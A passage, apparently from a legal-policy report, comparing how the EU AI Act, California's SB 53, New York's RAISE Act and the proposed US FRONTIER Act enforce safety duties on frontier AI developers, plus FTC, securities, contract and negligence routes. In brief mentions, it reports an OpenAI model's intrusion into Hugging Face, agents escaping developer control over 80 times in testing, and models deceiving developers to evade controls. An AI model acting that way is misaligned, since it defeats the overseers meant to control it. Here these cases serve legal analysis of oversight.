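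Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert. The Act doesn't give members of the public a right to sue a developer for breaching Article 55.

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, usually within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, and got the law and the facts right. On complicated technical assessments, EU courts have traditionally intervened only if the Commission made a manifest error. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. A recall would normally stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

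This system gives the Commission strong powers, but the Hugging Face intrusion exposed a possible gap. The AI Act's duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was one OpenAI used only internally. The Act may not cover a model that a company neither releases nor uses to serve customers, however dangerous the company's experiments with it are.

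### How SB 53 enforces a company's own rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

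SB 53 is an example of enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the law holds it to them. It works in four steps:

1. The statute lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It sets no minimum standard for any of them.
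2. The developer writes the framework and publishes it. It must review the document every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
3. The statute requires the developer to comply with its framework. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, failing to do so can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.
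4. The attorney general sues for the penalty, and a court decides whether the company broke its own rules. Nobody else can bring this kind of case.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to have two outside teams test, before each release, whether the new model can help people make biological weapons. If the company releases a model after only one team has finished, California's attorney general needs to prove only what the company promised and what it did. The state's legislators did not have to know how many teams were enough, because the people who knew most about the technology set a precise rule that the law made binding.

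But the company could have promised only "appropriate" testing, and the attorney general would then struggle to prove a breach. Because SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its promises but lets it make undemanding ones, its lawyers have a good reason to remove every number and deadline the statute doesn't require. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave developers' frameworks suggest that many were undemanding even before SB 53 took effect.

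A company can also put its ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause. That promise was in the voluntary policy, so the attorney general probably could not have enforced it under SB 53.

John Braithwaite, a co-author of the nursing-home study, proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982. In his version, a regulator had to approve each company's rules before they took effect and could reject lax ones. California left out this approval step, which would have required the state to hire people who can tell a good framework from a bad one before the law could start. SB 53 relies instead on publicity. Journalists and rival companies can read the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to explain why. Companies also can't make materially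 misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks. These pressures may discourage the worst frameworks, but companies already faced the pressure of publicity when they published frameworks voluntarily, before the law existed.

The penalty is also small. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A court might find many separate violations, but a company deciding whether to delay a release by a month would probably not worry much about the fine.

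Another weakness is in the law's precise rule on reporting incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. The intrusion might count under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to decide whether an incident met that description.

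Courts can also review whether California may impose such duties. xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A court refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the attorney general defended that decision on appeal in July, arguing that the law regulates only commercial speech. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information, so a developer could bring a similar challenge against it.

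### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

About a month after SB 53 took effect, an AI watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The group had no right to sue under SB 53, and OpenAI does not appear to have been penalized as of early December.

The Hugging Face intrusion led to a much larger case when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like conduct that SB 53 punishes, but those policies may not have been part of OpenAI's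 published framework.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is asking for fines of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

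Unlike the AI Office, California has no power under SB 53 to test a model or inspect a developer's systems, so Attorney General Bonta used his general subpoena power to investigate OpenAI before the lawsuit. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says the company otherwise sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to.

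Bonta's office may also need more technical staff. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain describe his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the law gives a private right to sue only to certain employees whose company retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk. Others can get around these limits by suing under different laws. In November four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

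### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The RAISE Act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office's permanent staff can compare many developers' frameworks and notice when one is unusually weak, whereas an attorney general's staff may work on one AI case and then move on. New York could learn more from the reports it receives than California does, if it hires enough people to read them.

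Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Under a law like California's, the attorney general may learn that a company has ignored its framework only when an employee reports it or an incident occurs. An auditor can look for problems earlier. But an auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its framework will give a good report to a company that promised very little.

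Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest without creating a large new agency. Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade group, said legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure.

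Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to these problems. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers have a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but they would also look for the organisation with the easiest requirements. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules to keep them independent, and a way for people to report misconduct. These measures would address dishonesty better than they would address auditors' lack of knowledge about what to measure.

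### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It developed from a 269-page draft on many AI topics they published in June. They split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill has three tiers of developers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

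| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit of compliance |
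| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would still write their own frameworks, as in California. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for them, and would have to review those requirements every year. The bill relies on these requirements to prevent undemanding frameworks, so the quality of the law would depend heavily on regulations that don't exist yet.

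The auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Unlike the signatories of the White House accord, the developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The biggest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether a company's promises were good enough and whether it kept them. The organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider restricting the model. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic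 risk, considering how likely and how large each was.

That test is a very broad principle. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The average loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 4%, the average loss is $40 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a small probability well enough to tell the two cases apart, so the organisation's result could depend mostly on its assumptions. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who bears the risk.

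The Under Secretary could revoke an organisation's licence if the organisation approved a model that turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organisation a reason to be strict with the developer, which is also its customer. But the bill would protect the organisation from almost all lawsuits by victims of a disaster, so it would have much less to lose than they would.

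The bill's rule on incidents is better than California's. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody got hurt, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. This would cover something like the Hugging Face intrusion.

The US Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce these federal duties if they had opted in to receive incident reports. But they could not start a case while the US Attorney General was suing the same company over the same violations, and any case they had already started would have to wait. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could bring a weak case to delay a state's stronger one.

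Only the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop. The Secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model, including its use inside the company, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the procedure could be very fast:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there isn't time.
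- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on the basis of new findings.

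With a limited exception, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would ask whether the order was lawful and properly reasoned, which is an easier test for the Secretary to meet than convincing the judge that the model is dangerous. Suing would not automatically suspend the order. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and that a deliberate violation would be a crime.

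The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. That makes one person clearly responsible for a decision that could do serious harm if it is wrong in either direction. Because the Secretary is a political appointee, they might restrict a company the president dislikes. The bill limits this risk by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress, and by eventually allowing a court challenge. It would also stop other federal officials from restricting models on these grounds in any other way, so the government could not repeat its informal interventions of June 2026 under the same justification.

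### Which state laws would survive?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and independent verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still apply their general laws to developers, so a case like California's against OpenAI, under unfair competition and nuisance law, would probably still be possible.

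In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override them. Lawsuits against Colorado's AI law did not settle the question, because the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court ruled on them.

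Informal pressure can achieve the same result as preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI law similar to California's. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

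Tech companies' main argument for preempting state AI laws is that they can't easily follow 50 different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about productivity and how quickly businesses adopt AI.

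The argument is fairly weak when applied to the existing frontier laws. These laws put their heaviest duties on a few rich companies. They also resemble each other, so a company that reports every incident within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. The argument would be stronger if states began to require different safety tests before release, because a developer would then have to satisfy the strictest state or withdraw its model there.

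Opponents of preemption say states have acted while Congress has not, and can adapt faster. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called a "generational mistake" in Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The freeze was also opposed by 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, who nevertheless thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. These views are consistent if one doubts that Congress will act, because a state law is better than a gap in federal law, even though it is a poor way to control a model that people use everywhere.

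On 19 November Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. This would remove much of the states' objection, but the industry would also get much less than it hoped for.

Courts might find it hard to compare a state's law with the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injure someone. Its deadline is stricter than the Act's, but its definition of an incident is narrower. The deadline may survive if a judge compares the laws provision by provision, but the Act may preempt the state's law if the judge compares them as a whole. Congress could avoid this problem by letting states add to the federal requirements regardless of which law is more protective overall.

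By early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a House vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him because he had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released its full text by 29 November.

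The current Congress ends in early January, and any bills it has not passed will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House Democrats could pass a version with floor preemption, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Fiefia, Schruers and Butler discussed the question on 1 December, and none of them predicted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

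Legislators also disagree about who should be able to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals, including a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

### How the laws compare

The FRONTIER Act column describes the version of July 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
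|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in detail** | Compute threshold of 10²⁵; two weeks to notify the Commission | Compute and revenue thresholds; 15 days to report incidents | Which developers it covers; 72 hours to report incidents | Three tiers of developers; 72 hours to report incidents |
| **Left broad** | How to assess and mitigate systemic risks | How demanding a framework must be | How demanding a framework must be | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
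| **Who fills in the detail** | Code of Practice, later technical standards, and the Commission | The developer | Mainly the developer | The developer, within minimum requirements from the Under Secretary |
| **Outside audit** | Not automatic, but the Commission can appoint experts to test a model | None (Illinois's similar law requires one every year from 2028) | None | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest |
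| **Who investigates** | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers | Commerce Department and federal and state attorneys general |
| **Who can fine a developer** | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A court, up to $1 million per violation | A court, up to $1 million, then $3 million | A court, up to $1 million per violation per day |
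| **Who can stop a model** | Commission | Nobody under SB 53's penalty clause | Nobody under its penalty provisions | Secretary of Commerce |
| **Who may sue a developer under the law** | Nobody, though businesses that use a model can complain to the AI Office | Attorney general; employees who suffer retaliation | Attorney general | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| **What courts review** | The Commission's decisions, with full power over fines | Whether the developer broke the law or its own framework | Whether the developer broke the law | Alleged violations, and emergency orders once they are final |

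## How can a voluntary promise be enforced?

California relied on laws much older than SB 53 when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and older laws can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the lack of enforcement the main weakness of soft law and suggests that insurers, business partners and consumer protection officials could partly make up for it.

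Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We will have an independent evaluator test every new model before we release it." The evaluator then asks for three more weeks. A rival is about to launch, so the developer releases the model without the evaluation and leaves the promise on its website. In the United States, five kinds of law might apply.

| Route | Who enforces it | What they must prove | What they can get | Main gap |
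|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general under similar state laws | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order, with large fines if the company later breaks it | The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence |
| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly | Fines, or compensation for investors | It protects shareholders, not the public |
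| Contract and procurement | The customer, which may be a government | The contract included the promise and the developer broke it | Damages or an end to the contract | Other people usually can't enforce it |
| Insurance | The insurer | The developer broke a condition or misdescribed its precautions | The right to refuse a claim or cancel the policy | Insurers may not cover the worst disasters |
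| Negligence | Anyone the model injured | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Compensation | Nobody can claim until harm has occurred |

### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of passing on users' personal details after promising not to do so without permission. No general US privacy law had required GeoCities to make this promise, but the FTC could act because the promise was false.

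The hypothetical developer might reply that it meant its promise but later changed its mind. This is a weak defence, because the promise was still on the website when new customers signed up. A hospital, for example, might have chosen the model because it believed outsiders had tested it. If the developer had publicly withdrawn the promise before the release, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. Deception law therefore does little to stop a company from dropping a promise openly.

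The FTC can also act before a model hurts anyone. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* that people who sue must show a concrete injury, while an agency can act on a potential risk.

A typical FTC case ends with an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further misstatements and may require outside assessments. The company faces fines if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated it. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has also found it harder to recover money for customers.

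Deception law may not cover a promise the developer made only to government officials, or one about a model it uses only internally. In both cases, it would be hard to find a customer whom the promise could have misled.

### The FTC investigation

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026, a day after six companies signed the White House accord, that the agency was investigating AI developers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation covers Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

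The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands. When that report appeared on 4 November, the FTC had not announced legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, or given a date for the testimony.

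The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies said about safety with what they did. It could also argue that their conduct was unfair, which wouldn't depend on any promise. It has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable for the harm if the agents hack someone.

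To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. This is harder than showing that a company skipped a test it had promised, especially if the agents attacked another company and did no obvious harm to consumers.

Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's AI task force, so the investigation may depend partly on the president's priorities. Sharma and Rozenshtein warn that new political leaders can change what an agency pursues, and that agencies struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay technical experts.

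### Why "we will" is easier to enforce than "we believe"

The developer could have written about independent evaluation in several ways.

| Published words | What an enforcer would need to show |
|---|---|
| "We believe each company should use an independent evaluator." | The executives didn't believe this when they said it |
| "We aim to use an independent evaluator." | The developer never seriously tried |
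| "We will use an independent evaluator before every release." | The developer released a model without an evaluation |
| "An independent evaluator tested this model before release." | There was no such test |

The White House accord mostly uses the first kind of wording. A company that signed it and never hired an evaluator could still truthfully say that it believes companies should hire one. To prove otherwise, an enforcer would probably need internal emails or a witness. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker can still mislead investors by leaving out how it formed the opinion, as a company might if it says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer.

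If the developer says "we will", the release itself shows that it broke its promise. That may be enough in a contract case, but in a fraud case the claimant would also have to show that the developer didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. The last sentence in the table is easier to challenge than any promise because it describes a past event that either happened or didn't. A journalist who asks a developer which evaluator tested its latest model may help an enforcer, because a false answer could be the basis of a deception case.

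A promise that uses the word "will" is still hard to enforce if the rest of it is vague. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "will" pace how it trains and deploys AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary "to have confidence that they are safe". An outsider can't easily prove that Anthropic broke this promise, because the test is the company's own confidence.

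On its website, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, but a customer can't tell from that phrase which ones it has already met. False statements about a voluntary commitment can still be unlawful. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that includes procedures for outside reviewers to examine the company's risk reports. If Anthropic told customers that a review had taken place when it had not, the FTC could treat that as deception.

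### Misleading investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). People who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement the company filed with the SEC beforehand was misleading about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. Their damages can't exceed the offering price, but in an offering this large, total damages could still be far greater than California's $1 million penalty.

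Investors who sue over later statements usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. They must also show that they lost money because the truth came out. Showing a loss could be difficult in the hypothetical case, because investors might welcome an early release and the share price might rise. Shareholders would then have no loss to claim for unless the model later caused trouble.

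The SEC doesn't need to prove that investors lost money. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges over statements it made about the 737 MAX's safety after fatal crashes, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Companies protect themselves by warning investors about risks. Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. After an IPO, US law also gives companies some protection for statements about future plans if those statements come with meaningful warnings. But warning that something might happen can still mislead investors if the company knows it already has. The hypothetical developer could not safely tell investors that an evaluation "may not always be possible" if it had just skipped one.

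Securities law is about investors' money, so it gives companies little reason to discuss harms that fall mostly on other people. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

### Contracts and insurance

A promise on a website is usually not a contract, because the developer hasn't exchanged it for anything. Standard customer agreements also often exclude promises made elsewhere. A large customer can solve this by putting the promised evaluation into its own contract. A bank that did so could reject the new model or claim for its losses without proving that anyone had lied. But it could also waive the requirement if it wanted the new model quickly.

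The US government has a stronger remedy under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly hides a breach of an important requirement when it requests payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can file these cases themselves and keep part of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million after a former employee accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with federal cybersecurity requirements. An employee of the hypothetical developer could bring a similar case if a federal contract had required the evaluation.

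But a government can use its purchasing power to press a company to relax its limits. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August. A divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

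Insurers can require an evaluation as a condition of cover. Marchant notes that some insurers required companies working with nanotechnology to have suitable risk management programs. Insurers can also act on false statements in an application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

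Insurers have less control over a company that can manage without insurance. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could therefore pay for most accidents itself. Anthropic said in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims might also get less if an insurer refused to pay because the developer had skipped a required evaluation.

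### Negligence and reasonable care

Suppose the new model helps a hacker shut down a hospital and a patient dies. Her family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her death. Causation might be the hardest to prove, because skipping the independent evaluation made no difference if the evaluator would have missed the problem too.

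The family could use the promise, along with industry codes and other developers' practices, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owners responsible even though radios were not yet standard equipment, because a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

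A company's own rules don't automatically set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a shop. The trial judge told the jury it could treat Wal-Mart's employee manual as showing what the company considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires. Jurors could still consider the manual as evidence, but they had to judge for themselves what a reasonably careful shop would do.

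A promise may be easier to enforce if somebody relied on it. Courts sometimes hold that a person who undertakes to protect others must do it carefully, especially if those others gave up other protection as a result. The patient's family would have a better case if the hospital had cancelled its own tests because the developer promised independent ones.

Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence claim to proceed, accepting at that early stage that a company could owe a duty of care to people who used its chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have involved.

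*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025, is closer to the hypothetical case. They allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model before a rival's, and that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. A jury deciding such a claim would have to consider how much testing a careful developer does before a release.

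Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. They sued under consumer protection laws, so they may not have to prove how the company caused each injury.

Negligence law is much less useful when a model is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A suit about a possible disaster needs another legal basis, such as the unfair competition law that four nonprofits used in California in November. Courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which would exclude many businesses hit by a cyberattack.

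### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

SB 53 gives developers a reason to write undemanding frameworks, and enforcing voluntary promises could give them a similar reason to promise less. If the hypothetical developer's lawyers see a rival sued over a broken promise, they may advise it to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

The developer's response should depend on the size of the penalty and on what it gains from the promise. Suppose a precise promise earns it 5 units, because some customers prefer a model that outsiders have tested. It has a 10% chance of breaking the promise, which it can reduce to 1% by spending 2 units on better planning. The table shows the developer's average gain.

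| Penalty for breaking the promise | Promise without better planning | Promise with better planning | No promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 80 | −3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 400 | −35 | −1 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the developer makes the promise but doesn't plan. A penalty of 80 makes planning worthwhile. With a penalty of 400, it stops making the promise. But if making the promise earned it 10 units, it would still do so at a penalty of 400, and would plan carefully. The objection is therefore strongest when penalties are very high and nobody rewards a precise promise. Customers, insurers and governments can weaken the objection by refusing to deal with developers that make only vague promises.

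The courts can also reduce the problem. Under the Wal-Mart decision, a company can set itself a high standard without automatically becoming liable whenever it falls short. And customers are better off without some of the promises that companies stop making, such as one that a developer would have broken whenever a rival was about to launch.

Research in other fields gives mixed evidence on whether the threat of penalties makes companies say less. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue companies over their forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology and pharmaceutical companies then issued more forecasts, which suggests that the fear of lawsuits had kept some of them quiet. But Thomas Linden and colleagues (2020), who compared 6,278 websites' privacy policies from before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, found that the policies became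 more specific on average, although some covered more topics in vaguer terms. The GDPR increased the fines that companies could face, but it also specified what they had to disclose, so they couldn't respond simply by saying less.

The evidence on AI developers is thin. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but competition is at least as likely an explanation as the law. thezvi thinks Anthropic's IPO filing downplays how much the company would sacrifice for safety, but prospectuses are normally cautious, and Anthropic has no earlier one for comparison. The lower average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 doesn't settle the question either.

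Some recent promises have become more specific even as the legal risks grew. The accord's signatories accepted their first deadlines on 3 December, seven weeks after the FTC's demands for information. They may have wanted to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law. It is too early to tell whether an actual penalty would make developers more careful or only make their promises vaguer.

Legislators could limit the damage by requiring a few disclosures. For example, a developer might have to name the independent evaluator that tested each new model, or state that there was none. The developer could still decline to promise an evaluation, but its customers would know whether one had taken place.

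## What makes a norm unsuitable for courts?

The watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in early 2026 could not take the company to court, because only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. A judge could have decided the question by comparing OpenAI's published framework with what the company did. Lawyers call a norm justiciable if it is suitable for a court to decide and a court is allowed to decide it. The term "non-justiciable," which critics often use to dismiss broad AI principles, covers several different problems, and a legislature would have to fix each one differently.

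### Four ways to fail in court

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The norm doesn't bind | The promise of "robust" controls in the White House accord | A statute or contract that makes it binding |
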